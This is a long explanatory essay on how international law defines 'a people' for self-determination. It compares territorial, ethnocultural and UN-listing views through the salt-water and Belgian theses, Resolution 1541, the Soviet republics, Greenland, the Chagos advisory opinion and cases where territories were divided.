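# Territorial and ethnocultural definitions of "a people" in international law

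## What depends on the definition of "a people"

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status: to form a state, to join an existing one, or to choose something in between. *Les visions des internationalistes du droit des peuples à disposer d'eux-mêmes* (Corten, 2014) notes that lawyers often trace the idea to Woodrow Wilson and Lenin. *Peoples* (Laurinavičiūtė, 2013) traces it further back, to the American Declaration of Independence and the French Revolution. After 1945, colonies relied on the right to claim independence from European states. Hardly anyone now doubts that it exists, but who holds it is disputed, because international law gives it to "all peoples" and has never defined a people.

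On the territorial definition, a people is the whole population of a state, colony or other bounded territory, whatever its ethnic make-up. On the ethnocultural definition, a people is a group with a shared culture, language, religion, descent or history, and usually a will to remain distinct. Where a cultural group and a territory's population coincide, both definitions pick out the same individuals and the choice between them makes no difference, but this is rare. Most states contain at least two ethnic or cultural groups, as *What's In a Name?* (Barten, 2015) points out, and virtually every African colony already did before independence.

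### The treaty texts

The United Nations Charter of 1945 mentions self-determination twice. One of the UN's purposes under Article 1(2) is friendly relations among nations based on respect for "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". Article 55 repeats the phrase as a reason for UN work on living standards, health, education and human rights. Both mentions are very general, and Corten observes that neither establishes a right to independence.

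In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Both treaties came into force in 1976, and both open with the same text, known as common Article 1, which begins, "All peoples have the right of self-determination." Under this right, peoples "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development. They may also dispose of their natural wealth and resources, and nobody may deprive them of their means of subsistence, so deciding who counts as a people can also decide who owns resources such as oil. Every state that joins either treaty, including those responsible for colonies, must promote the right of self-determination.

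The UN Human Rights Committee explained in its *General comment No. 12* (1984) that states placed this article apart from and ahead of all the others because individual rights cannot be effectively guaranteed unless peoples enjoy self-determination.

Corten finds no precise definition of a people in any of the instruments that state the right to self-determination. Laurinavičiūtė reports that the Supreme Court of Canada, in its 1998 opinion on whether Quebec could secede, called the meaning of the word "somewhat uncertain".

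Lawyers therefore have to rely on the wording of the texts. Laurinavičiūtė argues that the right of self-determination cannot belong to colonies alone, since the drafters of common Article 1 would then have had no reason to impose the duty on all states and mention the colonial powers separately. The wording is inconsistent on whether a territory holds one people or several. General Assembly Resolution 1541, which set out in 1960 how to recognise a colony, refers to "a territory and its peoples", and Barten takes the plural to show that several peoples can live inside one boundary. But the Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states refers to a government that represents "the whole people belonging to the territory". These phrases are weak evidence for either view.

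### People, population, nation, minority, state

A group's rights depend on whether it counts as a people, an indigenous people or a minority. In Barten's classification, a people has the right to self-determination, and an indigenous people has a form of that right that it exercises within the state where it lives. A minority has detailed rights concerning its language, culture and political participation, but no right to choose its political status.

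A *population* is everyone who lives in a place. A group has no rights merely by being a population, although under the territorial definition a colony's people and its population are much the same. Corten notes that in its 1975 opinion the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, referred to the population of the territory when it meant the people of Western Sahara.

A *state* is a legal person with a territory and a government. A people can exist without a state, as colonial peoples did, and it keeps its rights after gaining one. A people exercises external self-determination when it settles the international status of its territory, while internal self-determination concerns its relationship with its own government. Torroja Mateu (2023), in *Self-determination and Access to Independence under Current International Law*, attributes the external right to colonial and occupied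 peoples, and the internal right to the whole population of a state, which may settle the status of its territory without discriminating against any part of that population.

*Nation* causes the most trouble because writers use it in two senses. In Article 1(2) it means a member state, while in phrases such as "the Kurdish nation" or "the Basque nation" it means a cultural community, with or without a state. Corten links the ethnocultural definition to this second sense and to the nineteenth-century "principle of nationalities", the doctrine that each nation should have its own state. The meaning of "people" also varies. Barten remarks that in Canada, the United States and Australia, countries built by settlers, it has a civic and almost territorial sense.

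International law has no binding definition of a *minority* either, but most lawyers use the one Francesco Capotorti, a UN special rapporteur, proposed in 1977. He defined a minority as a group that is smaller than the rest of a state's population and not dominant in it. Its members are nationals of the state, differ from the rest in ethnicity, religion or language, and show, at least implicitly, solidarity in preserving what makes them different.

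A minority is very close to an ethnocultural people. In 1989 a meeting of experts under UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, listed seven features of a people, including a common history, language and ethnic identity. A group needs only some of the seven, but it must also have the will to be a people or the consciousness of being one. The lawyer Jane Wright, whom Barten quotes with approval, found it hard to think of a minority that would fail most of this test. The territorial definition makes the distinction easy, since it treats a minority as one part of a people. Under the ethnocultural definition, minorities and peoples differ in very little except their rights, which may explain why no intergovernmental document has adopted the experts' list.

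### Three ways to identify a people

Corten sorts the views of international lawyers into three "conceptions", a classification that Ouellet (2024) adopts in *Decolonisation and Self-Determination à géométrie variable*. Two are the territorial and ethnocultural definitions above, though Corten calls the ethnocultural one "national". Under the third, which he calls "constitutive", a people is whatever the United Nations has recognised as one, in practice mainly through the General Assembly's list of non-self-governing territories.

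The territorial definition is best understood as a procedure that first delimits a territory and then identifies the population that goes with it, regardless of language, religion or descent. Corten's example is the Congolese people, who on this view are the inhabitants of the unit that Belgium had marked out as its colony. The definition must restrict which territories count, because otherwise every county would contain a people. For places that are not yet states, the territory must be geographically separate from the metropole, the state that rules it. Many lawyers take this to mean separate by sea. Corten judges that the territorial conception has dominated since the 1960s among states, and probably among scholars as well.

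Under the ethnocultural definition, a people is a group that shares objective features, such as a language or religion, and whose members want to go on existing as a distinct community. Ouellet, who prefers this definition, treats whether a group qualifies as a question of fact to be settled case by case. The definition does not refer to borders, so one state may contain several peoples and one people may live in several states.

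Under the constitutive or listing position, a group is a people because the Assembly has recognized it as one, so there is no separate question of fact to settle. The Assembly began listing territories in 1946, and in 2014 Corten counted 17 entries, among them Western Sahara, Gibraltar and New Caledonia. Recognition can also come by resolution, as it has for the Palestinians, who are not on the list. The listing position and the territorial definition differ over what would count as evidence that a group is a people, but they are easy to treat as one view because the listed places are territories and the two usually pick out the same peoples.

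The UN removed New Caledonia and French Polynesia from its list of non-self-governing territories and later put them back. Under the territorial definition, their status as peoples did not change, because their geography had not changed. Under a strict listing view, each people lost its right to self-determination when its territory was removed and regained it when the territory was relisted. The two positions also differ on Namibia, which fails a test of separation by sea because it shares a land border with South Africa, which ruled it. Ouellet notes that Namibia was nevertheless one of the few exceptions to the UN's practice of treating only overseas colonies as non-self-governing.

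Ouellet's main case is the Soviet Union, whose non-Russian republics the Assembly never listed. A Kazakh lawyer in 1960 who accepted the territorial definition could still have argued over whether deserts and mountains counted as "geographical separation". On the listing view, only the Assembly's votes would have mattered. Ouellet thinks the republics met the Assembly's own criteria but stayed off the list because the USSR had enough support in the Assembly. He concludes that a political list cannot settle which peoples are colonial.

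Corten raises a more basic objection to the listing position. The Assembly's choices are arbitrary unless it applies criteria, and those criteria will be territorial or ethnocultural, which brings back one of the definitions the listing position was supposed to replace. He also reads the UN's practice as mostly declaratory, meaning that the UN acknowledged peoples it took to exist already. That seems the better reading, because the Assembly wrote criteria for itself in 1960 and would hardly have needed them if its vote alone made a people. The listing position does describe who had the power to get a claim heard, but it is a weak account of what a people is.

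### Jennings's objection

In *The Approach to Self-Government*, the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings (1956) attacked Wilson's doctrine of self-determination as ridiculous. "On the surface it seemed reasonable: let the people decide," he wrote, but the people cannot decide anything until someone decides who the people are. Writers on the subject have quoted the passage ever since, and Whelan's *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* begins with it.

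The objection is that a vote needs a list of voters. If the voters are to choose that list, someone must first decide who may vote on it, and the same problem arises again. Eventually a person or body outside the vote has to define the group, and that choice may determine the result.

The three positions differ on who decides which groups are peoples. On the territorial definition, it is largely the colonial power, which drew the boundary for its own purposes. On the listing position, it is a majority of governments in the General Assembly. On the ethnocultural definition, the group seems at first to decide for itself, through its will to be distinct, but others have to accept its claim. Corten warns that where the criteria are as subjective as history or ethnicity, the party able to impose its reading will prevail. Nigeria's civil war is an example. The Ibo of Biafra tried to leave the new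 state and lost, and Barten quotes a later lawyer's remark that the Biafrans "would have been a people had they won".

Jennings shows that "let the people decide" cannot be the whole of the rule. This does not make self-determination meaningless, since many rights depend on a prior decision about who holds them. The right to vote, for example, depends on a statute that fixes the voting age.

### Colony T

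An invented case shows how much the prior decision can matter. Colony T has 1,000,000 inhabitants, 600,000 of group A and 400,000 of group B. Another 800,000 members of B live in the neighbouring state N. T's B members live together along the border with N. Everyone in T votes on whether to join N, and 90 per cent of T's B members and 10 per cent of its A members vote yes.

| | Inhabitants of T | Yes | No |
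|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600,000 | 60,000 | 540,000 |
| Group B | 400,000 | 360,000 | 40,000 |
| All of T | 1,000,000 | 420,000 | 580,000 |

If the count is by territory, 42 per cent agree, and T stays out of N with all its inhabitants. The law of decolonisation would ordinarily handle the case this way. The jurist Antonio Cassese, whom Laurinavičiūtė quotes, wrote that the ethnic groups within a colony "are not at liberty to choose by themselves their external status".

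If a people is defined as an ethnocultural group, the B of T are entitled to decide for themselves. Nine in ten of them said yes, so they and their district join N, while A stays out. No individual's preference has changed, but the outcome is reversed for 400,000 people.

A strict reader of the ethnocultural definition might object that the people is all of B, including the 800,000 in N. Counting them probably would not change the result, because 360,000 of the 1,200,000 voters have already said yes in T, and union passes if slightly more than 30 per cent of the B in N agree. On the listing position, the result depends on whether the General Assembly has already voted to list T. If it has, the territorial count applies. Otherwise, there is no people in T with a right to choose, and the ballot has no legal force.

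Under the territorial count, 420,000 people fail to get what they voted for. Under the group count, only 100,000 do, made up of the 40,000 of B who wanted to stay out and the 60,000 of A who wanted to join. This difference should not decide the definition, because the vote was not about dividing the colony. A had no chance to say whether it would accept a T without the border district, and the 540,000 who voted no may have meant to keep the country whole.

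A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, would face the same choice if it deferred to peoples by letting a people's own decision settle a matter even where it would have chosen otherwise. If it knew exactly what every inhabitant of T wanted for T, it would still have to decide whether 42 per cent of one people had agreed or 90 per cent of another.

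## The salt-water thesis and the Belgian thesis

Chapter XI of the UN Charter is the legal basis for the General Assembly's list of non-self-governing territories. It deals with colonies but never uses the word, and during the 1950s governments disagreed about which populations it protected. Belgium argued that it covered subordinated groups inside independent states as well as overseas colonies, a position known as the Belgian thesis. Most governments came to apply the narrower salt-water thesis, under which a territory counts as a colony only if sea separates it from the state that rules it. The outcome determined which populations could seek UN help in becoming independent.

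### Article 73 and the duty to report

Article 73, which opens the chapter, applies to UN members responsible for "territories whose peoples have not yet attained a full measure of self-government". These members accept "as a sacred trust" the obligation to promote the inhabitants' well-being, and they agree to develop self-government and take account of the peoples' political aspirations. Paragraph (e) requires them to regularly send the Secretary-General statistics and other technical information on economic, social and educational conditions in the territories, as far as security and constitutional considerations allow.

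Most of these promises are hard to enforce because nobody can easily prove that a government has neglected a sacred trust, but anyone can see whether a report has arrived. *Defending Empire at the United Nations* (Pearson, 2017) describes how the modest duty to report became one of the most bitterly contested parts of the chapter. In 1947 a UN committee wrote a standard form with questions on everything from fisheries to malaria cases. A later committee of sixteen states, half of them with colonies, examined the answers. Egypt, India and the Soviet Union wanted political information too, which Britain, France and Belgium refused to discuss. A French official wrote in 1952 that if his government went on reporting, it did so out of "pure courtesy".

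The Charter contains no list of the territories and no rule about who should draw one up. Colonial governments insisted that the choice was theirs, while their critics said it belonged to the General Assembly. In the early years each government in effect decided for itself. *Chapter XI of the United Nations Charter in Action* (Kunz, 1954) names the eight that reported: Belgium, France, Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The United States included Alaska and Hawaii. Kunz adds that many Latin American republics also had territories but did not report on them. Portugal and Spain had not yet joined the UN, so they had no obligations under Chapter XI. The first list therefore covered only the territories that eight governments had volunteered, nearly all of them overseas.

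### Belgium's argument

Belgium's ambassador to the UN, Fernand van Langenhove (1954), in *The question of the aborigines before the United Nations*, gave the Belgian thesis 96 pages. He had already put the case to the General Assembly's committee on human rights, as the record of the United Nations' *Third Committee, 446th Meeting* (1952) shows. With the additions of his colleagues, the argument has four premises:

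1. Article 73 covers territories whose peoples lack full self-government, and its wording contains no condition about where those territories lie.
2. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had bound every member to treat "the native inhabitants of territories under their control" justly, and Chapter XI continues that duty.
3. Many independent states rule indigenous populations that do not govern themselves.
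4. Those states deny that Chapter XI applies to them and send no reports, so these populations have lost a protection that they had under the League.

It follows that every state with such a population owes it the duties in Article 73. In *Budget du Ministère des Affaires Etrangères et du Commerce Extérieur*, a report to the Belgian parliament, Le Hodey (1953) concludes that countries in America, Africa and Asia with "under-developed" populations inside their own frontiers have the same obligations as the so-called colonial powers.

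The recurring examples come from the Americas. Kunz cites an article on the indigenous communities of Peru alongside the Belgian government's own material. Alan Burns, a former British representative on the UN's Trusteeship Council, wrote in 1957 of "internal colonialism" in the Americas. Pearson reports that he meant the Amerindians of Latin America, under rulers of Spanish descent, and the Native Americans of North America. Van Langenhove also cited small states that a "great power" had absorbed after the Second World War, and separatist movements inside newly independent states.

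The premise about wording is strong, because nothing in Article 73 refers to the sea. But the article does refer to territories, which makes it hard to apply to a group scattered among the rest of a population. The premise about the League is weaker. Joseph Nisot, another Belgian delegate, held that the duties in Chapter XI were "scarcely less general" than the League's earlier duty in Article 23(b) of the Covenant. But Kunz notes that the phrase "sacred trust" comes from Article 22, which concerned only the mandates, the former German and Ottoman territories that the League supervised. The drafters of 1945 therefore borrowed their language from a narrower duty. The claim that such populations existed and that their governments did not report on them was hard to deny.

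Belgium was not asking for these groups to become independent. Van Langenhove told the committee that the conference which drafted the Charter had accepted self-determination as a right to self-government, not to secession. He also doubted that the peoples of Africa and New Guinea could yet govern themselves. He said Belgium would read the draft before the committee as covering all "backward indigenous populations" in the care of a more developed nation. Under the Belgian thesis, Peru would have had to send the UN statistics on its indigenous communities, but would not have had to offer those communities a referendum. Both the thesis and the ethnocultural definition allow for peoples inside existing states, but the thesis defines them partly by their supposed backwardness. That criterion is hard to reconcile with van Langenhove's own examples from Eastern Europe, whose peoples he thought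 fully able to govern themselves.

The next speaker, Jamil Baroody of Saudi Arabia, gave a largely territorial answer. He defined a people as a group whose special ties distinguish it from the surrounding population, which sounds ethnocultural. But he added that, a few minorities aside, the group included everyone within the boundaries of a state, and his examples included the inhabitants of India and the population of British Honduras, both very mixed. He also gave a reason to treat overseas rule differently, saying that the fate of a people thousands of miles from the metropole could hardly be an internal matter. Distance makes a claim to be one country less believable, but it does not distinguish overseas colonies from territories ruled overland, since Tashkent is farther from Moscow than Tunis is from Paris.

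### Does Belgium's motive weaken the argument?

Belgium ruled the Congo and did not want the UN to interfere there. Pearson has no doubt that the thesis was connected to a wish to shield abuses in Belgium's African colonies from criticism. Le Hodey's report supplies some evidence for this. Just before its passage on the duties of all countries, it denies that any provision of the Charter puts Belgium's work in the Congo under UN control. The Royal Colonial Institute of Belgium published van Langenhove's pamphlet.

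British officials used a similar argument. Burns complained of a "Salt Water Fallacy", an idea he took from a 1947 speech by Hilton Poynton, another British official. The fallacy was admiring countries that expanded over land while condemning those that expanded over sea. Poynton concluded that the British Empire was as much a single unit as the Soviet Union. The UN could remove the inconsistency he described either by treating Soviet Central Asia as a colony or by no longer treating Kenya as one. Poynton preferred the second option.

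This gave other delegates good reason to distrust the Belgians and the British, but it does not refute their premises. Whether Article 73 covers the indigenous peoples of Peru depends on the article's text and on how Peru governs them, and someone with no empire could make the same case. The motive matters more for claims we would have to take on trust. For example, Burns, who had spent 42 years in the Colonial Service, wrote that people in British colonies were freer than the inhabitants of many independent countries.

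Belgium's interest also seems to have gone beyond self-defence. A document of the Chambre des Représentants, its lower house of parliament, records that the government helped draft a convention of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. Belgium also contributed to the agency's programme for the aboriginal populations of the high Andes. These efforts required little of Belgium and did not affect the Congo, so they are modest evidence of sincerity. Pearson judges Belgium's motive harshly but still thinks the Belgians had identified a real gap in the UN's protection.

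### The criteria in Resolution 1541

The General Assembly adopted its lasting criteria in Resolution 1541 on 15 December 1960, the day after its general declaration against colonialism, Resolution 1514. Resolution 1541 sets out twelve principles for deciding whether a state must report under Article 73(e). Principle IV creates a prima facie duty to report on a territory that is "geographically separate" and "distinct ethnically and/or culturally" from the country that administers it. If a territory meets both conditions, Principle V also allows administrative, political, juridical, economic or historical elements to be considered. These support the duty to report if they arbitrarily place the territory in a position of subordination.

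The test for a colony therefore contains an ethnocultural condition. If geographical separation were enough, the Isle of Wight would count as a colony, although it is as English as the mainland. Portugal, which claimed that its African possessions were Portuguese provinces, objected to a criterion of racial or cultural difference. Its delegate said that this was because his country opposed all discrimination by race or colour. Senegal's delegate called the possessions' status as provinces a legal fiction.

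The ethnocultural condition compares the territory's population with the ruling country's, and it does not require the territory to hold a single ethnic group. Angola met it because Angolans differed from the Portuguese, although they also differed from one another. Cultural difference therefore helps a territory qualify as a colony, but once it qualifies, the people is defined territorially, as everyone in the territory, whatever their culture.

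The Assembly has not applied the condition consistently. Ouellet points out that the list once included Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, islands off Canada whose inhabitants were all settlers from France. In 1960 many states wanted to count the Canary Islands as a Spanish colony, although Spanish settlers had populated them long before. The Assembly left the Canaries out of its resolutions, and Colombia's delegate warned that improvising such lists was highly dangerous.

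### How "land, sea or other natural obstacles" became sea

Resolution 1541 does not define "geographically separate". Three earlier resolutions, 567, 648 and 742, were more specific. The Assembly adopted them in 1952 and 1953 as lists of factors for deciding whether a territory had become self-governing, and all three mention "separation by land, sea or other natural obstacles". Ouellet argues that the shorter phrase in Resolution 1541 meant the same. The older lists were about two and a half times as long, and the six-state committee that drafted the new principles used resolutions 648 and 742 as background. No state on the committee raised concerns about the nature of the separation.

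When a larger committee debated the draft, Spain's delegate mocked the criterion by asking whether a strait would be enough or whether it took an ocean. The Philippines asked how it applied to states made up of islands. Liberia's delegate replied that the idea was self-explanatory. According to Ouellet, none of them proposed that only the sea should count.

Ouellet is right that the text contains no such restriction, but his own reading is less certain than he suggests. The older phrase helped to decide when a territory had stopped being dependent, which is a different question from what makes it a colony. "Separation by land" also most naturally describes a case like Alaska, where another country lies in between. Kazakhstan borders Russia, so counting it as separate depends on the disputable claim that deserts and mountains are "other natural obstacles".

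The way the Assembly applied the criteria settled the matter. In Resolution 1542, adopted on the same day, it listed Portugal's territories and noted that Spain had agreed to supply information about its own. It never did anything similar for the Soviet Union or China. The only two listed territories that were not overseas were Alaska, on which the United States had volunteered reports, and Namibia, a former League mandate. In neither case had the Assembly used Principle IV to classify land that a state had conquered on its own borders as a colony.

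### The Soviet republics and Tibet

To argue that the Soviet republics were colonies, Ouellet needs to show that they were culturally different from Russia and subordinate to it. The difference is easy to show for Central Asia, where most people were Muslim and spoke Turkic or Iranic languages. As evidence of subordination, he lists the tsars' conquests and the Soviet conquest in 1919 of Ukraine, which had briefly been independent. Russians held the most important party posts in the republics. Internal passports recorded each person's nationality and gave Russians more freedom to move, and so many settlers arrived in Kazakhstan that Kazakhs were only 30 per cent of its population in 1979.

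The economic evidence is less convincing. In 1990 output per head was 46.9 per cent of the Soviet average in Tajikistan and 52.1 per cent in Uzbekistan, against 115.5 per cent in Russia, but most large states have poor regions, and Ukraine was slightly above the average. Ouellet also sees a sign of exploitation in the Central Asian republics importing more than they exported, because they sold cheap raw materials and bought manufactured goods. A region that receives more goods than it sends may equally be receiving a subsidy. The political evidence is much better and is probably enough for Principle V, which requires a position of subordination but not poverty.

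The Soviet Union could point to its constitution, which gave each republic a right to secede. The delegate of the Republic of China, the government in Taiwan that then held China's seat at the UN, replied that trying to use this right was a serious crime. He said that "a colony is a colony", whether a state had expanded overseas or overland.

Many speakers in the 1960 UN debates on colonialism criticized the Soviet Union or China. The United States described the Soviet Union as the largest colonial empire in the world. Britain spoke of mass deportations and of the Baltic states. Italy included China's expansion into Tibet in the history of colonialism, and Ireland, itself a former subject nation, wanted the declaration against colonialism to protect all peoples, mentioning Tibet by name. When Soviet delegates objected that such remarks interfered in their internal affairs, Belgium answered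 that every colonial question concerns territory under some state's sovereignty, so any other empire could have made the same objection.

By Ouellet's count, about 20 of the 99 member states took Soviet colonialism to fall under one or both of the two resolutions. The rest either disagreed or did not express this view. Ouellet treats the 20 states' speeches as evidence of what the resolutions meant, and they do show that the salt-water reading was not common ground in 1960. But some of the speakers, such as Spain, Portugal and South Africa, had the same motive as Belgium, and the United States was the Soviet Union's main rival. Speaking against Soviet rule also committed a government to much less than voting to list Kazakhstan would have.

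### The defence of a limit

A plausible defence of the salt-water thesis is that the Assembly needed some limit on which groups could claim independence, and that a wider rule would not have passed. Few people defend the sea as a moral boundary. Several of the new states had separatist movements, as van Langenhove had pointed out in 1952, and many Latin American states ruled large indigenous populations. Their governments were unlikely to vote for a rule that brought the UN into their territory. Without their votes, colonies in Africa and Asia might have lost the Assembly's support. The limit also reassured existing states that they would not break up. Photini Pazartzis, a lawyer whom Ouellet quotes, thinks the salt-water test served to separate secession from self-determination.

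This explains why governments wanted a limit, but not why the limit should be water. Principle V already excluded groups that were not subordinate. The Assembly could also have required a territory to have its own internal boundary and administration, which would have included Kazakhstan and excluded scattered minorities. But applying this rule would have meant judging how each state treated its regions, and hostile majorities could have abused it. The salt-water test can be applied by looking at a map, although Spain's question about straits was fair.

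The limit also suited the Soviet Union, which gained most from it. Van Langenhove reported Stalin's view that the Soviet Union favoured the secession of colonies and opposed the secession of regions next to Russia, a policy that matches the salt-water thesis. The defence persuasively explains why the Assembly acted as it did, and it may even justify the bargain, given how many people it helped to free. But it does not show that the Soviet republics were not colonies. The Assembly's list did not help their peoples, who became independent only in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed.

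### Alaska, Hawaii and Greenland

The UN list of non-self-governing territories does not fully match the salt-water thesis, under which territories across the sea from the state governing them would be listed as colonial and others would not.

| Territory | Does sea separate it from the ruling state? | Did its population differ from the ruling state's? | Place on the UN list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | Yes | Yes | Until 1954 |
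| Hawaii | Yes | In part, after heavy settlement | Until 1959 |
| Alaska | No, Canada lies between | In part, after heavy settlement | Until 1959 |
| Saint-Pierre and Miquelon | Yes | No | For a time |
| Namibia | No, it borders South Africa | Yes | Until independence in 1990 |
| Kazakhstan | No, it borders Russia | Yes | Never |

Alaska was on the UN list of non-self-governing territories although it did not meet the salt-water test, and Hawaii and Greenland were removed from the list although they still met it. All three were removed because the ruling state had integrated the territory into itself and the General Assembly accepted that the people had thereby attained self-government.

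Principles VIII and IX of Resolution 1541 later required that the people of an integrated territory gain complete equality with those of the state they join, and that integration follow from their freely expressed wishes, through a process based on universal adult suffrage. Alaska, Hawaii and Greenland were integrated before the resolution, so their integration did not break it, but it compares poorly with these conditions. In Alaska, Ouellet reports, the census had undercounted the native population, and not all of them could vote in the referendum on statehood. Settlers, who had outnumbered them since about 1940, decided the result. Voters in Alaska and Hawaii could choose only between statehood and remaining a US territory, not independence. Greenlanders had no referendum when Denmark incorporated the island.

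Ouellet argues that UN politics explains why the United States and Denmark could do what the Assembly stopped Portugal and Spain from doing. The cases also differed in substance. Alaska and Hawaii became states with full representation in Congress, and Greenland gained seats in the Danish parliament, while most Africans in Portugal's "provinces" had nothing comparable. But the later standard required consent as well as equality, and consent was doubtful in Alaska, Hawaii and Greenland. The Assembly did not ask for a vote of Greenland's inhabitants before accepting that the island had freely decided.

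Denmark has since changed its position. The preamble to its Self-Government Act of 2009 recognises that the people of Greenland is a people under international law with the right of self-determination. Greenland had been off the UN list for 55 years and did not return to it, so the recognition came from Denmark and did not depend on a decision of the Assembly. Under section 21 of the act, the people of Greenland decide whether to become independent. If they choose to, the two governments negotiate an agreement, which needs the approval of Greenland's parliament, of Greenlanders in a referendum and of the Danish parliament.

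Greenland was still part of the Danish kingdom in January 2026, when Donald Trump renewed his demand that the United States acquire it. Denmark's prime minister and several other European leaders replied that Greenland belongs to its people, and that only Denmark and Greenland could decide matters concerning them.

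## How the UN treated each colony as one people

Resolution 1541 gave governments a way to recognise a colony but left open whether its inhabitants were one people or several. The General Assembly came to treat each colony's inhabitants as a single people through its declarations in 1960 and 1970 and its decisions on how to count votes in particular territories. The International Court of Justice stated this rule explicitly in 2019. However, the Assembly approved the division of a few territories.

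### The declarations of 1960 and 1970

The Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, its general declaration against colonialism, on 14 December 1960 by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. Paragraph 2 gives "all peoples" the right to self-determination in nearly the same words as common Article 1 of the 1966 covenants, and its wording favours neither the territorial nor the ethnocultural definition.

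The territorial reading comes from paragraphs 5 and 6 of General Assembly Resolution 1514 (1960). Paragraph 5 requires the transfer of all powers to "the peoples of those territories", without distinction of race, creed or colour, so Britain could not comply by handing Kenya to its white settlers, or to the Kikuyu alone. Paragraph 6 declares that any attempt to disrupt "the national unity and the territorial integrity of a country" is incompatible with the UN Charter.

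Governments disagreed about what "country" meant in paragraph 6 of General Assembly Resolution 1514. If it meant only an independent state, the paragraph protected new states against secession. If it included colonies, the paragraph also stopped a colonial power from splitting off and keeping a useful part of a colony before independence. Indonesia argued that the Netherlands was disrupting Indonesia's unity by keeping West New Guinea, and Spain made a similar case against Britain over Gibraltar. On their reading, the inhabitants' wishes hardly mattered because the territory already belonged to the country claiming it.

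The General Assembly adopted Resolution 2625, the declaration on friendly relations between states, without a vote on 24 October 1970. It gives a colony a status "separate and distinct" from the territory of the state that administers it until the colony's people have exercised their right of self-determination. Under another clause, which lawyers call the safeguard clause, the declaration does not authorise anyone to break up an independent state that respects self-determination and so has a government representing the whole people of its territory.

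Applied to Angola, which Portugal ruled until 1975, the resolutions work as follows:

1. Angola is a colony under the criteria of Resolution 1541.
2. Angola's territory is legally distinct from Portugal's, so its independence takes nothing away from Portugal and is not secession.
3. Portugal must transfer power to the inhabitants without regard to race or creed, so every group in Angola shares in the decision.
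4. Until then, nobody may detach part of Angola.
5. After independence, the safeguard clause protects Angola's borders as long as its government represents the whole population.

The Bakongo, who live in northern Angola and in both of the neighbouring Congos, never get to decide their own status under this scheme. Paragraph 6 prevents a separate choice before independence, and the safeguard clause prevents one afterwards. Many lawyers have asked whether a state that shuts part of its people out of government loses the clause's protection. Even if it does, the excluded group gains a remedy for mistreatment without being recognised as having been a people all along.

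Gros Espiell accepted this limit in *The Right to Self Determination* (1980), a study for the UN. He wrote that a people has no right of secession where it lives "freely and voluntarily" under the legal order of a state. He added that the state's territorial integrity must be real and not a legal fiction, a condition that would have ruled out Portugal's claim that Angola was a province. But he also defined colonial and alien domination as any domination that "the people concerned freely regards as such". Jennings's objection applies to this generous test, since someone has to identify the people first.

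In a parallel study of the basic concepts, the Romanian lawyer Aureliu Cristescu described a people as a social entity with a clear identity and a relationship with a territory, even if it has been wrongfully expelled from there. He warned against confusing peoples with minorities. His description is closer to the ethnocultural definition than the Assembly's practice was, and its inclusion of expelled peoples matters for the Chagossians, whom Britain removed from their islands.

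### The whole-territory rule in the Chagos opinion

No UN resolution explicitly states that the inhabitants of a colony are one people. The clearest authority for treating them as one is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019). The Chagos islands are some 2,000 kilometres from Mauritius, and Britain governed them as a dependency of its Mauritian colony. In 1965 it detached them to form a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory, and then removed the inhabitants so that the United States could build a military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Mauritius became independent in 1968 without the islands.

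The General Assembly asked the Court whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. The Court reasoned that self-determination was already part of customary law in the 1960s, and that the right is defined "by reference to the entirety of a non-self-governing territory". It relied on paragraph 6 of Resolution 1514, reading "country" there to include a colony. A colonial power could therefore detach part of a colony only with the free and genuine consent of the territory's people. Mauritian ministers had agreed to the detachment in 1965, but they were negotiating with the power that ruled them and could withhold independence. The Court did not accept their agreement as genuine consent. By 13 votes to 1, it found that decolonisation was incomplete and that Britain must end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Joan Donoghue, the American judge,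 dissented because she thought the Court should have declined to answer.

The result depends heavily on an administrative arrangement. Summers (2019) records Britain's argument that it had attached Chagos to Mauritius for "administrative convenience", a common practice. That is probably true, but the arrangement could have been different. Britain had also governed Seychelles from Mauritius, but it made Seychelles a separate colony in 1903, and the Seychellois became independent as a separate people in 1976. If Britain had also separated Chagos in 1903, the Court would have had no Mauritian claim to uphold. The Court considered where the line ran when the right to self-determination applied, not whether the line was sensible. This at least denied Britain the power to redraw it just before independence.

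The rule also determines whose consent counts. In 1965 Mauritius had around 750,000 inhabitants, and Chagos had fewer than 2,000. A free vote across the colony in favour of the detachment would apparently have satisfied the Court's test, even if every Chagossian had voted against it.

Klabbers (2019) criticises the Court for shrinking self-determination "to fit the decolonization context but not much else". He thinks that in other settings it is now mostly a right to be heard and taken seriously. The Court said it was confining itself to decolonisation because of the question the Assembly had asked. The opinion is therefore strong evidence about colonies but weak evidence about how to define a people elsewhere.

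### Where the UN accepted a division

International lawyers usually cite four cases in which a territory's population split or was absorbed by a neighbour: British Togoland, the British Cameroons, Ruanda-Urundi, and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands. The first three were trust territories, former German colonies that Britain or Belgium administered under UN supervision. Lawyers usually contrast these cases with Mayotte, an island in the Comoros.

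| Territory | Whose votes decided | Result | UN response |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Togoland, 1956 | The whole territory | 93,095 for union with the Gold Coast, 67,492 for separation | Approved the union |
| Northern Cameroons, 1961 | The north alone | 146,296 for Nigeria, 97,659 for Cameroon | Endorsed joining Nigeria |
| Southern Cameroons, 1961 | The south alone | 233,571 for Cameroon, 97,741 for Nigeria | Endorsed joining Cameroon |
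| Ruanda-Urundi, 1962 | No popular vote on division | Two governments, each wanting its own state | Accepted two states, 93 votes to none, 10 abstentions |
| Ellice Islands, 1974 | Ellice Islanders alone | 3,799 for separation, 293 against | Observed the vote and accepted the result |
| Mayotte, 1976 | Mayotte alone | 99.4 per cent for staying French | Declared the vote null and void, 102 votes to 1, 28 abstentions |

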